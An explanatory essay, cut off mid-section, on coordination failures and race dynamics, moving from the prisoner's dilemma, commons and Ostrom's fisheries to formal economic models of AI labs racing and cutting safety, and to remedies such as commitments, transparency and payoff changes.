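# Race dynamics and coordination failures: how competition produces outcomes nobody chooses, and the limits of global coordination

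## How people can produce an outcome that none of them wants

A coordination failure is a result that is worse for everyone involved than another result they could have reached together. For example, fishing fleets can deplete the stocks they all depend on, and two countries can each spend heavily on weapons and end up no safer than before. Many such failures grow out of races, in which competitors benefit from getting ahead and caution slows them down. "Race dynamics" is a common name for these pressures. Economists and political scientists study these situations with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, and biologists study a related pattern in evolution. People in such a situation may be sensible, well informed and even kind, and still produce an outcome that none of them wants.

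### Two herders, one meadow

The best-known model is the prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who worked on military strategy at the Rand Corporation, an American research institute, usually get the credit for finding it in 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker explained the game with a made-up story in which a prosecutor tempts two robbers to betray each other. *Reflections on the Commons*, the first chapter of the political economist Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990), sets out the same game with two herders.

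Anna and Ben share a meadow that can feed only a limited number of animals well. Each can keep their herd to half that number or graze as many animals as will sell at a profit. The table shows their profits for the season, with Anna's first.

| | Ben limits his herd | Ben overgrazes |
|---|---|---|
| Anna limits her herd | 10, 10 | −1, 11 |
| Anna overgrazes | 11, −1 | 0, 0 |

If Ben limits his herd, Anna earns 10 by limiting hers and 11 by overgrazing. If he overgrazes, she loses 1 by limiting hers and breaks even by overgrazing. Overgrazing leaves her one unit better off in either case, so she overgrazes. Ben faces the same figures and does the same, so both earn nothing when they could have earned 10 each. Their choices form a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no one can gain by changing only their own, and it is the only one in this table. Promises do not help, because even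 if Ben swears to limit his herd and Anna believes him completely, she still earns more by overgrazing.

The game changes if the neighbours stop buying from any herder who overgrazes while the other holds back, cutting that herder's profit from 11 to 9. Everything else stays the same. Anna now does best by limiting her herd if Ben limits his, but she still does best by overgrazing if he overgrazes. The game has two equilibria, one with small herds and one with a ruined meadow, and both herders prefer the small herds. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt, after a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone.

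In the assurance game, two people who both want to cooperate can fail to do so simply because they distrust each other. With these figures, Anna should hold back if she thinks Ben is more likely than not to do the same. With other figures, she would need more confidence in him. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a shared stag is worth 4, a hare 3 and a failed stag hunt nothing, so a hunter should go after the stag only if more than 75 per cent sure that the other will too.

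The two games need different remedies. In the prisoner's dilemma, somebody has to change the payoffs, for example with a fine or a contract that a court will enforce. In the assurance game, it may be enough for each side to see what the other is doing. If a government wrongly believes that its rival would cheat on any agreement, it will keep racing needlessly, even though the rival would stop if it could be sure that others would too. The opposite mistake is worse for the side that makes it, because a player who trusts the other side in a real prisoner's dilemma gets the payoff of −1.

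The case for defecting also depends on the players meeting only once. Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play a hundred rounds, and the pair did not settle into constant defection. John Nash, commenting on their draft, pointed out that when play has no fixed end, a threat to defect forever after the first betrayal can sustain cooperation. Herders who meet every spring can make that threat, but competitors for a prize that settles the contest for good can't, because there are no later rounds in which to carry it out.

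### The pasture open to all

With more players, each one bears a smaller share of the damage they cause. In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, the biologist Garrett Hardin (1968) describes a pasture that any herdsman may use, an example he took from an 1833 pamphlet by William Forster Lloyd. A herdsman who adds an animal receives nearly all the proceeds from its sale, which Hardin writes as +1. The overgrazing it causes affects all the herdsmen, so the one who added it bears only a fraction of −1. Each herdsman therefore keeps adding animals.

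Hardin's figures, a gain of 1 and a total damage of 1, would leave the group no worse off. For there to be a tragedy, the damage has to exceed the gain. Suppose ten herdsmen share the pasture, and an extra cow gains its owner 1 but causes a loss of 3 in grazing, split equally among the ten. The owner bears 0.3 of that loss and comes out 0.7 ahead, while the group is 2 worse off. If all ten add a cow, each gains 1 and loses 3.

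The same arithmetic applies to pollution, except that people put something into the commons instead of taking something out. Hardin thought private property could save a pasture, but since nobody can fence the air, pollution had to be limited by law or taxation, which he described as "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon". His main subject was population, and he wanted to end people's freedom to decide how many children to have. His few paragraphs about the pasture have had far more influence than that demand.

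A similar problem arises when people must pay for a shared benefit. For example, ten people might each have 10 coins. Whatever they put into a common pot is tripled and split equally among all ten, whether or not they contributed. If everyone contributes everything, each goes home with 30. But each coin returns only 0.3 to the person who put it in, so someone who keeps all 10 while the others contribute everything goes home with 37, and the other nine get 27 each. Enjoying a shared benefit while others pay for it is called free riding. If everyone does it, each person ends up with 10 coins instead of 30. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that self-interested people will not act for their common interest unless their group is quite small or something compels or specially rewards them.

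Ostrom accepted the logic of these models but objected to how policy writers applied them. Prisoners cannot change the prosecutor's terms because they are in jail, whereas fishers and herders can often talk, make rules and punish those who break them. Policy writers assumed that such groups were trapped too, and concluded that only a government or private ownership could get them out.

Her example is the inshore fishery at Alanya in Turkey, where about a hundred fishers fought over the best spots in the early 1970s, sometimes violently. After more than ten years of trial and error, they had a system in which the licensed fishers drew lots every September for named sites, spaced so that no net blocked the next. Until January each boat moved one site east every day, and after January one site west, which gave everyone an equal chance at the migrating fish. The system needed hardly any policing,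 because a cheat who went to a good site would meet the boat whose turn it was. The fishers settled the few breaches at the local coffeehouse.

Much older cases exist. Tobias Haller and colleagues describe Swiss commoners' organisations that have managed alpine pastures and forests for centuries, and in the village of Törbel, according to Swissinfo, clear rules for the shared meadows, forest and water channels go back to a treaty of 1483. From such long-lived systems Ostrom drew eight conditions:

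1. There are clear limits to the resource and to who may use it.
2. Rules on use and upkeep suit each other and local conditions.
3. Most users have a say in changing the rules.
4. The monitors are users, or answer to them.
5. Penalties start small and grow with repeated offences.
6. Disputes have a quick, cheap forum.
7. The government accepts the users' right to organise.
8. Where the resource belongs to a larger system, management has several layers.

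She also reported failures, including two other Turkish fisheries, some Californian groundwater basins and irrigation projects in Sri Lanka. Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor-Tomás later reviewed more than a hundred studies that had assessed the conditions, and about two-thirds supported them. That is good evidence that Hardin's herdsmen, who do not talk and have no rules, are a special case, but it is weaker evidence about rival states or world markets. Alanya's fishers knew one another, could see one another's boats, and lodged their signed list every year with the mayor and the local gendarme, but states have no comparable authority above them.

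### When the restrained disappear

So far the trouble has come from incentives. Anna looks at the figures and picks the row that is best for her, and she would choose differently if the figures changed. Hardin's essay also makes an argument about selection, which he took from the physicist Charles Galton Darwin. Suppose a country appeals to its citizens' consciences to have fewer children. Some will heed the appeal more than others. Those who ignore it will have more children, who inherit or learn their parents' attitude, so the conscientious will be a smaller part of the population in each generation. This happens even if nobody calculates what is best for them, as Anna does.

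Competition can select against people who show restraint, which makes persuasion much less useful. A speech that persuades half the herders to hold back does the meadow some good this season. But if holding back also makes herders sell up sooner, the ones it persuaded will be gone in ten years. Selection can also change what people want, so an outcome that everybody dreaded at the start may suit all those who remain.

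Scott Alexander's blog post *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) brought the two mechanisms together for a wide readership. Its title comes from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*, in which Moloch, an ancient god of child sacrifice, stands for whatever has gone wrong with civilisation. Alexander asks who keeps a system going if everyone in it hates it, and answers that no one need be in charge. He imagines a country whose rules require everyone to give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, and to join in killing anyone who refuses, objects or fails to enforce the rules. All the citizens obey because they expect the others to obey. This is close to an assurance game, since they could all stop if each were sure that the others would stop too.

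He then gives fourteen cases, from arms races and sweatshops to cancer and the US Congress. In one of them, rats land on an island with plenty of food and spend their leisure on art. They multiply until food is short. A sect that gives up art to forage loses slightly fewer of its young, and after enough generations there are no artists. The rats are a case of selection, but the sweatshop case can involve foresight or selection. An owner may cut wages because he foresees bankruptcy, or he may refuse, go bankrupt and leave the trade to owners who did cut them, and the two histories look the same from outside.

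Alexander finds a common pattern in these cases. Competitors for something such as profit, votes or offspring get a chance to gain more of it by giving up something else they value. Those who take the chance prosper, and the rest must follow or disappear. Once all have followed, their relative positions are roughly the same as before, but they have lost what they gave up. He calls this a "multipolar trap", multipolar because power lies with many independent actors, and a trap because any actor that leaves it on its own loses.

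Alexander names four restraints that have kept competition from reducing life to bare survival. Resources may for a time be so plentiful that wasteful competitors survive. Bodies have limits, so even a sect intent on growing cannot have more than about one baby per mother every nine months. Markets and elections partly reward those who give customers and voters what they want. And people coordinate through governments, guilds, friendships and social codes. He argues that technology weakens the first three, for instance when machines replace workers whose consent employers used to need, and he doubts that coordination will be enough by itself. The essay ends by calling for a single "Gardener" over everything, a superintelligent machine that shares human values. This is one version of what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton.

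The general argument is sound as far as it goes, but fourteen examples cannot show how often real competition comes close to it. Alexander concedes that evolution is less harsh than the island, and he gives a case where selection fails because the trait is not passed on reliably. Quiverfull, a Christian movement that favours very large families, reckoned that if 2 per cent of the population had eight children per couple while everyone else had two, their descendants would be half the population within three generations. But according to one of the movement's own articles, 80 per cent of very religious children leave the church as adults. At that rate, an average of 1.6 of a couple's eight children stay, which is too few to replace the parents, so the movement shrinks.

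*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply on the blog Nintil, finds the essay too pessimistic because it seems to assume that people are wholly selfish, and suggests that even 95 per cent selfishness would make a difference. This objection works well when the problem is incentives. In the herders' table, overgrazing gains a herder only one extra unit, which a little concern for Ben outweighs. The objection is weaker when the problem is selection, because slightly generous people must also survive as long as ruthless ones. The name Moloch has still caught on, and Language Log's *Moloch's bargain* notes that El and Zou borrowed it for a paper on AI.

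### What turns competition harmful

Competition also produces a great deal that people want. Alexander's own example is a coffee plantation in Ethiopia whose owner would sacrifice anything for an edge over other plantations. But Americans will stop buying the coffee if it gets too bad, and the pickers will go elsewhere if the work gets too miserable. Even a prisoner's dilemma may benefit outsiders. The public gains when both robbers confess, and customers gain when two shops undercut each other, though both shops would earn more at a high price.

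Competition can lead to bad outcomes when part of the harm falls on people who cannot refuse it. Suppose a new pesticide raises a coffee plantation's yield but makes coffee drinkers ill, and the drinkers don't know. Growers who refuse to use it now have higher costs than those who do, so the same competition that used to keep the coffee good pushes growers to use the pesticide.

Competition also does harm when the prize depends on relative position. If every country halved its armed forces, the balance between them would be much the same and all would save money, but a country that halves its forces alone may be invaded. Parents who take a second job to outbid others for a house near a good school end up with the house they would have had anyway, and less time at home, once the other parents do the same. Such contests are not always wasteful, since a race to be first with a vaccine leaves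 the world with a vaccine. Whether they are wasteful depends on what the competitors give up to get ahead and who bears the loss. When the technology is dangerous, whoever finishes first may win the prize while an accident harms people who never took part. Formal models of teams that skimp on safety start from this situation.

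## A model of teams that cut safety to finish first

Suppose several teams are trying to build the first very powerful AI. Whoever finishes first takes the prize, and careful teams are slower. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes this situation with a model that fits on a few pages, and economists writing in 2026 still compare their own models with it. Little in the model is specific to AI, so it also applies to other races in which the winner gains a great deal and may cause a disaster by hurrying.

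### The rules of the race

The model has n teams, each with a capability c drawn at random from 0 to µ, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions don't affect this risk, because the losers never switch on an AI.

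The number µ measures how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. A team that abandons every precaution gains one point. If µ is 10, one point rarely makes up for a difference in skill, but if µ is 0.1, the winner depends almost entirely on who takes fewer precautions.

A team receives 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues call e the enmity between the teams. When e is 0, a team does not care who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for it as a disaster. Enmity in this sense depends on how bad a disaster would be, as well as on how much a team minds losing to a rival. Suppose winning is worth 1 to a team, losing 0, and a disaster −1. On a scale where a disaster counts as 0 and a win as 1, losing falls halfway, so e is 0.5. If a disaster is worth −9 instead, losing comes to 0.9 and e is only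 0.1.

### When no team knows who is ahead

In the simplest version, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to this, since people knew their own resources and knowledge but not how hard the problem was. The teams are in the same position, so they all choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n.

Now let one team lower its safety by a very small amount, ε. Its score rises by ε. This changes the result only if its best rival was ahead by less than ε, which has probability ε/µ. In that case the team wins, which is worth s, where it would have watched a rival win, which is worth (1 − e)s. The difference is es, so on average the cut brings in

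ε × es/µ.

The cut also has a cost. The team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and each of those wins is now more likely, by ε, to end in disaster. The average loss is

ε × 1/n.

While the gain exceeds the loss, every team keeps cutting. While the loss exceeds the gain, every team adds precautions. They settle where es/µ equals 1/n, which gives

s = µ/(en).

If this value is greater than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Otherwise, they take fewer precautions as the number of teams grows, as they mind losing more, and as skill matters less.

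With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 1, safety is 0.5, so the race ends in disaster half the time. Each team wins half the races and half of its wins are safe, which gives it an expected payoff of 0.25. If both had chosen complete safety, each would still have won half the races, with an expected payoff of 0.50.

Both teams would prefer that, but neither will stay there. A team that alone lowers its safety level from 1 to 0.9 wins about 60 per cent of the time and raises its expected payoff to 0.54, while the careful team's falls to about 0.40. The careful team then has reason to cut safety too. This resembles the herders' first game, except that each team chooses from a range of safety levels instead of between two options.

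### What the teams know about each other

Teams usually know something about their own strength. Suppose there are again two teams, with e = 1, and one sets its safety at half its capability. Its score is then the other half. If the other team has capability x and chooses safety s, it wins when the first team's capability is below 2(x − s). Its expected payoff is proportional to s(x − s), which is largest when s is x/2. Each team therefore does best by halving if the other does, so this is an equilibrium. For any number of teams n and any enmity e, the equilibrium safety level is s = x/(en − e + 1), capped at 1.

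When µ is 1, the strongest possible team therefore chooses a safety of 0.5, the same level every team chose in ignorance. All weaker teams now choose less, so the risk of disaster rises from 0.50 to 0.67.

If all capabilities are public, only the gap between the two best teams matters. When e is 1, the runner-up has nothing to lose and will drop every precaution if that puts it in front. To stay ahead, the leader must keep its safety no higher than its lead. When enmity is lower, the runner-up gives up sooner, so the leader's safety is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1.

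The table shows the probability of disaster that follows from these choices.

| Teams (n) | Enmity (e) | Weight of skill (µ) | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 0.013 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.22 |

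Ignorance is the safest condition in every row. Public information is the most dangerous when skill matters a lot and enmity is high. Under private information, only weak teams cut safety, and a weak team can win only if all the others are also weak, which becomes very unlikely as µ grows. Under public information, even two highly skilled teams will cut safety if they are close in skill. With two teams and µ at 10, public information is therefore about seven times as risky as private information.

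Armstrong and colleagues' formulas do not support their general rule that danger grows with what teams know about their own and each other's capabilities, and they note the exception themselves. In the third row, where enmity is 0.5, making capabilities public lowers the risk from 0.56 to 0.42. At an enmity of 0.1, the risk would fall from 0.39 to 0.10. A runner-up that can see it is well behind, and does not much mind losing, lets the leader finish carefully. A weak team that cannot see its rival keeps taking risks, because it can win only if the rival is weaker still and even less careful. When skill counts for more, secrecy is safer even at an enmity of 0.5. With two teams and µ at 10, the risk is under 1 per cent if capabilities are private and about 5 per cent if they are public. Armstrong and colleagues therefore advise secrecy where skill matters a good deal or enmity is high, and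 more sharing where both are low.

Adding teams can reduce the risk when information is private, but never when it is absent or public. In the table, with µ at 10 and private information, five teams are safer than two because the best of five is rarely weak enough to gamble with safety. But at full enmity this happens only when µ is above about 7.3, where the risk is under 3 per cent, so this is a poor argument for splitting teams up. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging groups to merge.

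### Luck, and what a lead is worth

In the 2013 model, the highest score always wins. Research is less predictable, and *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states. A number m, called decisiveness, sets how reliably the leader wins. A state with a lead of 0.2 points wins 55 per cent of the time if m is 1, and 88 per cent if m is 10. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the 2013 one.

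Luck makes states more careful, because cutting safety slightly no longer improves their chance of winning much. It also changes the result about information. In the main simulation, where µ is 1.44 and enmity is 0.9, public information is safer than private when m is below about 6 and more dangerous when m is higher. Even at higher m the difference need not be large, because with the same µ and enmity but no luck, the 2013 formulas give a risk of 0.49 for both public and private information. As in the older result, states that know nothing, even about themselves, never run more risk than states that know only their own strength.

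Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the two effects with the Cold War. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States hurried to build its own long-range missiles. By 1961, when the United States learned the estimates were wrong, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Openness might have prevented that race. In the space race, however, a public success, the launch of Sputnik, made President Eisenhower speed up an American satellite programme he had not been rushing. The missile case fits the model imperfectly, because Khrushchev was bluffing and players in the model never hold false beliefs.

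### Enmity and the size of the disaster

In the 2013 model, every team minds every rival's success equally. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that enmity varies with the rival and with what the technology can do. The United States would presumably have taken fewer risks over the atomic bomb if it had been racing Britain rather than Nazi Germany, and no state will risk much to be the first to build a slightly better tank.

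The 2013 model also treats a disaster as equally bad for everyone. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let states differ on this, a state that cares less about disasters takes more risks, and so does its rival, even if that rival is careful. When they also let the loser's tests cause disasters, both states take less care, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions.

In the 2013 model, the prospect of a worse disaster makes teams only somewhat more cautious. With two teams, private information and µ at 1, raising a disaster's harm from 1 to 9, as in the example above, lowers the risk from 0.56 to 0.39. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that the size of the catastrophe has no deterrent effect in a race where players decide when to deploy. The catastrophe enters every player's payoff, so it cancels out of the comparison that determines when they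 deploy.

In the model, teams also know exactly how much each precaution slows them down and how much risk it removes. Nobody building a new technology knows this. If teams have to guess, the ones that think the danger is small will cut the most precautions, and the winner will tend to be a team that underestimated the danger, so the model is probably too optimistic on this point. It may be too pessimistic in assuming that every precaution slows a team down, since customers avoid products that harm them and some safety work pays for itself.

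### Waiting for a safer version

Real developers can also wait until they understand a technology better, or use a weaker version that they already understand. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that have these options. In each period the states may gain knowledge, and each decides whether to deploy the technology and how powerful a version to use. A state that uses the most powerful version it can build is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster. At the highest of three levels of knowledge the technology is completely safe, so a state that waits may be able to deploy it without risking a disaster.

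In this model a close race can be safer, whereas in the 2013 model with public information it is the most dangerous kind. A state that is somewhat behind, hates losing and has a crude version that works reasonably well will deploy it at once, because it may not get another chance. If it catches up, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better. When enmity is moderate, or the crude version is too weak to win with, the state that is behind waits, and the race becomes dangerous when it draws level.

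Stafford and colleagues also found that safety research can backfire. In a numerical example with low enmity, two states hold back from using the most powerful version of a technology as long as each use carries a risk of disaster above about 20 per cent. Once the risk falls below about 17 per cent, both use it at every stage, and the total danger is higher than before. Further safety improvements then reduce the danger, because the states can't use it any more often. The example describes the safest equilibrium, so states that fail to coordinate on it may do worse. Safety research is more likely to help among bitter rivals, who would deploy the technology anyway.

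In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) describe firms that delay deployment to learn from what happens to their rivals. This free riding can leave too few firms in the market. They also find that, under some conditions, the advantage of being first makes firms deploy too early.

### More firms, and one that holds back

The 2013 model has no cost of entry and no budget. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that must divide limited resources between speed and safety. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people.) If the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes into speed, and the resulting AI is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

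The model also has a critical number of firms, above which they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Below it, each firm expects to gain from reaching AGI. Wioletta Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the paper's three authors work, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. The effect of giving each firm more computing power reverses at the same number. With few firms, it can make the race safer because they spend some of it on safety, but with many firms it adds to the danger. Restricting computing power could therefore make the race safer when there are many firms but more dangerous when there are few.

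Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm can gain by credibly committing to a slower, safer course, because its competitors respond by slowing down. The same thing happens in the simplest version of the 2013 model. With two teams, e = 1, µ = 1 and no information, suppose one team makes a binding public commitment to complete safety. The other team's best response is then to choose a safety level of about 0.82 instead of 0.5. The careful team wins only a third of the races, but it wins them all safely, so its expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.33. Its rival's expected payoff is 0.54, and the risk of disaster falls from 0.50 to 0.12.

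With more competitors, one team's restraint achieves less, since the others are still racing each other. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs going from AI that automates the engineering of AI to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, they take 18 months, and the probability of catastrophe is 75 per cent. Under a common rule on how much computing power goes into research, they would take 69 months, and the probability would be about 4 per cent. If only one lab follows the rule, the others slow down only partly, and most of the benefit is lost. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are not estimates, so the comparison matters more than the figures.

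Gan also finds that if every lab published its discoveries immediately, the labs would slow to the pace they would have chosen together. This is compatible with the 2013 warning about information, because in that model publicity shows the teams who is ahead without changing the lead. In Gan's model, publication gives every lab the discovery itself, so no lab can get ahead. Actual releases fall short of this because they come late and labs keep some of their research private.

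In the 2013 model, a promise of complete safety works only if it is irrevocable. Once the rival has settled on a safety level of 0.82, the careful team would do better by cutting its own to about 0.70, and a rival that foresaw this would not have slowed down so much. This problem arises because each team chooses only once. As *Racing to Ruin* (2026) points out, questions about watching rivals and coordinating over time cannot arise in such a race. Teams that can keep adjusting their speed could each hold back for as long as the other does, but Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, find that hidden capabilities make this mutual restraint harder to sustain.

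## A model of two firms that can slow down

In September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies had called for slower development, the economists Fudenberg and Koh asked when two firms would slow down without a government forcing them to. The firms in their model care only about profit and choose their speed at every moment.

### Speed, safety and profit

Each firm chooses how fast its capability grows, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, representing the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the leading firm is at or below the threshold. Once it passes the threshold, a disaster may strike at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, meaning the rate at which disasters strike, may grow as the leader moves further past the threshold. A firm that stays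 level with the threshold is pacing, which means it moves at speed g and creates no risk.

The parameter α measures how much a firm gains from its own progress, and β measures how much it loses from its rival's. If α is 2, an advance of 0.01 in a firm's own capability raises its profit by about 2 per cent. If β is 1, the same advance by its rival lowers the firm's profit by about 1 per cent. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. Both firms discount future profits at a rate r.

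This race has no finishing line. Neither firm can win it outright, and it goes on until a disaster ends it.

Because the hazard can change during a race, Fudenberg and Koh reduce it to one number, the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard under which a race starting at the threshold would be worth as much to the firms as it is under the actual hazard. If the actual hazard is constant past the threshold, the two are equal.

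### The two cutoffs

The main theorem compares the effective hazard with two cutoffs, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α.

Racing instead of pacing makes a firm faster by 1 − g. If both firms race, each one's profit grows faster by (1 − g)(α − β), because the rival's progress offsets part of the gain. When the hazard is below this figure, the extra growth is worth more to the firms than the risk. But if the rival will race regardless, its progress hurts a firm whether or not that firm slows down, so a firm that slows down gives up the full (1 − g)α. Slowing down alone is worthwhile only if the hazard is higher than (1 − g)α.

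With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0. The table shows the value of a firm's future profits per unit of current profit when r = 3. In the fourth column, the leader is so far ahead that its rival will not catch up.

| Effective hazard | Both race | Both pace | Leader paces, rival races | Which can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.435 | 0.400 | 0.333 | Racing |
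| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.400 | 0.333 | Racing or pacing |
| 1.3 | 0.303 | 0.400 | 0.333 | Pacing |

The rates look high only because the unit of time is arbitrary. Dividing them all by 30 gives a discount rate of 10 per cent a year and cutoff hazards of about 1.7 and 3.3 per cent a year.

When the hazard is below 0.5, the firms prefer racing together to pacing together. They race forever, so a disaster is certain eventually, but they would lose only future profits, and they discount distant ones. Binding agreements would not lead them to pace, because racing is what both firms prefer and not a coordination failure between them. The people who would want them to slow down are not players in the game. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would be more willing to pace if they took some account of the harm to society.

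Between 0.5 and 1.0, both firms prefer pacing, but mutual racing is also an equilibrium, much as in the herders' assurance game. Above 1.0, mutual racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm with a lead at the threshold would slow down for a while even if its rival never did.

### Why one firm cannot get there alone

Suppose the effective hazard is 0.9, and one firm is at the threshold with a lead of 0.1. If it races from the start, its future profits are worth 0.345. If it paces while its rival races, the gap closes at a speed of 0.5 and the rival draws level after 0.2 units of time. If the rival then starts pacing too, the leader's future profits are worth 0.370. If the rival keeps racing, the leader has to start racing again without its lead, and its future profits are worth 0.340. The leader therefore paces only if it expects the rival to start pacing after drawing level, which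 it cannot ensure on its own.

The threat that John Nash described for the repeated prisoner's dilemma can keep both firms pacing. Each firm paces until either one races, and then races forever. If the hazard never rises above the upper cutoff, the threat is credible, because racing is the best reply to a rival that races. Pacing can then last whenever the firms prefer it to racing together. The threat works because neither firm ever wins for good, so there is always time left to carry it out.

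The firms must also start early enough. If they are already past the threshold, they have to stop until the threshold catches up, and their existing systems remain dangerous while they wait. With a constant hazard of 0.9, or 3 per cent a year, two firms that are level will wait if the pause needs to last less than about 3.7 years. If it needs to last longer, they race on forever, even in the equilibrium where they would otherwise have paced.

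### Faster safety work and low risk

Faster safety progress favours pacing because firms give up less by pacing. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall from 0.5 and 1.0 to 0.2 and 0.4. Two firms facing a constant hazard of 0.45 can then sustain permanent pacing, which they could not do before, and universal racing is no longer an equilibrium.

This has a limit when the hazard starts at zero and grows in proportion to the distance past the threshold. Racing can then remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can, because the firms move past the threshold so slowly that the danger takes a long time to build up.

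A higher hazard also favours pacing, so research that makes it less dangerous to be past the threshold, without moving the threshold, could tip firms from pacing into racing. Stafford and colleagues found a similar effect, in which making a technology safer tempted states to use it more often. Whether safety research encourages restraint therefore depends on whether it lets firms advance further without danger or makes it less risky to go too far.

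Below the lower cutoff, the main theorem rules out permanent pacing from a level start at the threshold, but it does not establish that the firms must race. Fudenberg and Koh show that they must race forever if r plus the effective hazard is greater than (α² + β²)/(α − β), which is 5 in the example. Each firm can secure the racing payoff by racing, and under this condition no other course gives the two firms a larger combined payoff. The table's discount rate of 3 is too low to meet the condition, but a rate of 5 would meet it at any positive hazard.

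More patient firms have other ways to cooperate, but these are not necessarily safe. For some hazards between the two cutoffs, if r plus the hazard is less than α, there is an equilibrium in which the firms take turns, one racing past the threshold while the other waits. Both earn more than they would by pacing, but they remain exposed to disaster.

### Progress that the rival cannot see

So far, each firm could immediately see what the other was doing. But AI companies often have internal models that are more capable than the ones they have released. To represent this, Fudenberg and Koh add a lag L between when a firm develops a capability and when it deploys it. Until the firm deploys the capability, its rival cannot see it, and it produces no profit or danger.

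A firm that secretly starts racing has L units of time before its rival can respond. By then it has a lead of L(1 − g), which it keeps even if the rival races from then on. A longer lag makes secret racing more tempting. In the middle region, if the hazard always stays below the upper cutoff, pacing is an equilibrium only up to a critical lag.

The critical lag depends heavily on the hazard. With the figures above and a constant hazard of 0.6, it is about 0.09 units of time, which is 2.6 years on the annual scale, or about three months in an industry where profits, discounting and danger all moved ten times as fast. On the annual scale, the lag rises to about 18 years at a hazard of 0.9 and falls to zero at 0.5, so secrecy is most damaging when the firms only slightly prefer pacing to racing. When the effective hazard is at or above the upper cutoff, firms can keep pacing at any lag, because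 a firm would not want to race even if nobody could see it.

A firm can therefore gain by letting others see its unreleased work. Fudenberg and Koh suggest outside evaluators based inside the companies, and give METR, a group that tests AI models, as an example.

*Racing to Ruin*, a companion paper from July 2026, models firms that can never start again once they stop. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and the danger eventually outweighs the gain from further progress, both stop in time. If firms take too long to notice, racing forever can become an equilibrium, because a firm that stops falls behind and remains in danger until its rival notices.

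Quicker news does not always help in that model, however, because it also reduces what a firm loses by waiting for the other to stop first. When the firms trust each other only moderately, somewhat quicker news can eliminate the equilibrium in which both stop immediately, and much quicker news can restore it. If each firm thinks the other is too likely to be a type that never stops, they race until disaster strikes.

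### The suicide region

The model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, first posted in December 2025, gives a much bleaker answer. Two players could each deploy a technology worth V, at a cost of I. The technology works safely with probability π, and otherwise causes a catastrophe in which each player loses D. If it works, the player that deployed first gets almost all of V.

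Suppose V is 60, I is 10, π is 0.5 and D is 100. A player that deploys first expects 30 from the prize, minus 50 for the risk of ruin and 10 for the cost, which comes to −30. A player that lets its rival deploy gets no prize and faces the same risk of ruin, so it expects −50. Each player therefore tries to deploy first, even though it expects to lose by doing so.

If D doubles to 200, the payoffs become −80 and −100. Deploying first is still better by 20, because both payoffs include the same loss from ruin. When D is 100, a player wants to deploy first if the prize is worth more than 20, but deployment yields an expected gain only if the prize is worth more than 120. The paper calls the range between these values the suicide region. When D is 200, the region stretches from 20 to 220, so a worse catastrophe widens the range in which players deploy at an expected loss.

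The size of the disaster, D, cancels out of a player's decision to go first, but the chance of success, π, does not. If π falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the prize must be worth 100 instead of 20 before a player wants to go first, because the technology is less likely to succeed. D does matter to a player that thinks itself more careful than its rival, and gives it an extra reason to hurry. If it puts its own chance of success at 0.6 and its rival's at 0.5, deploying first also spares it an expected loss of 10 when D is 100, and 20 when D is 200.

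The paper proposes remedies that change the payoffs. In the example, guaranteeing the second-place player about 45 per cent of the prize would raise the point at which players deploy to 220, where the expected gain covers the expected ruin of both. A deposit of twice D, which a player would forfeit by deploying without a safety certificate, would do the same. The paper concedes that no one could post such a deposit against global ruin, but a smaller one would still discourage deployment somewhat.

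### What the rival does if you wait

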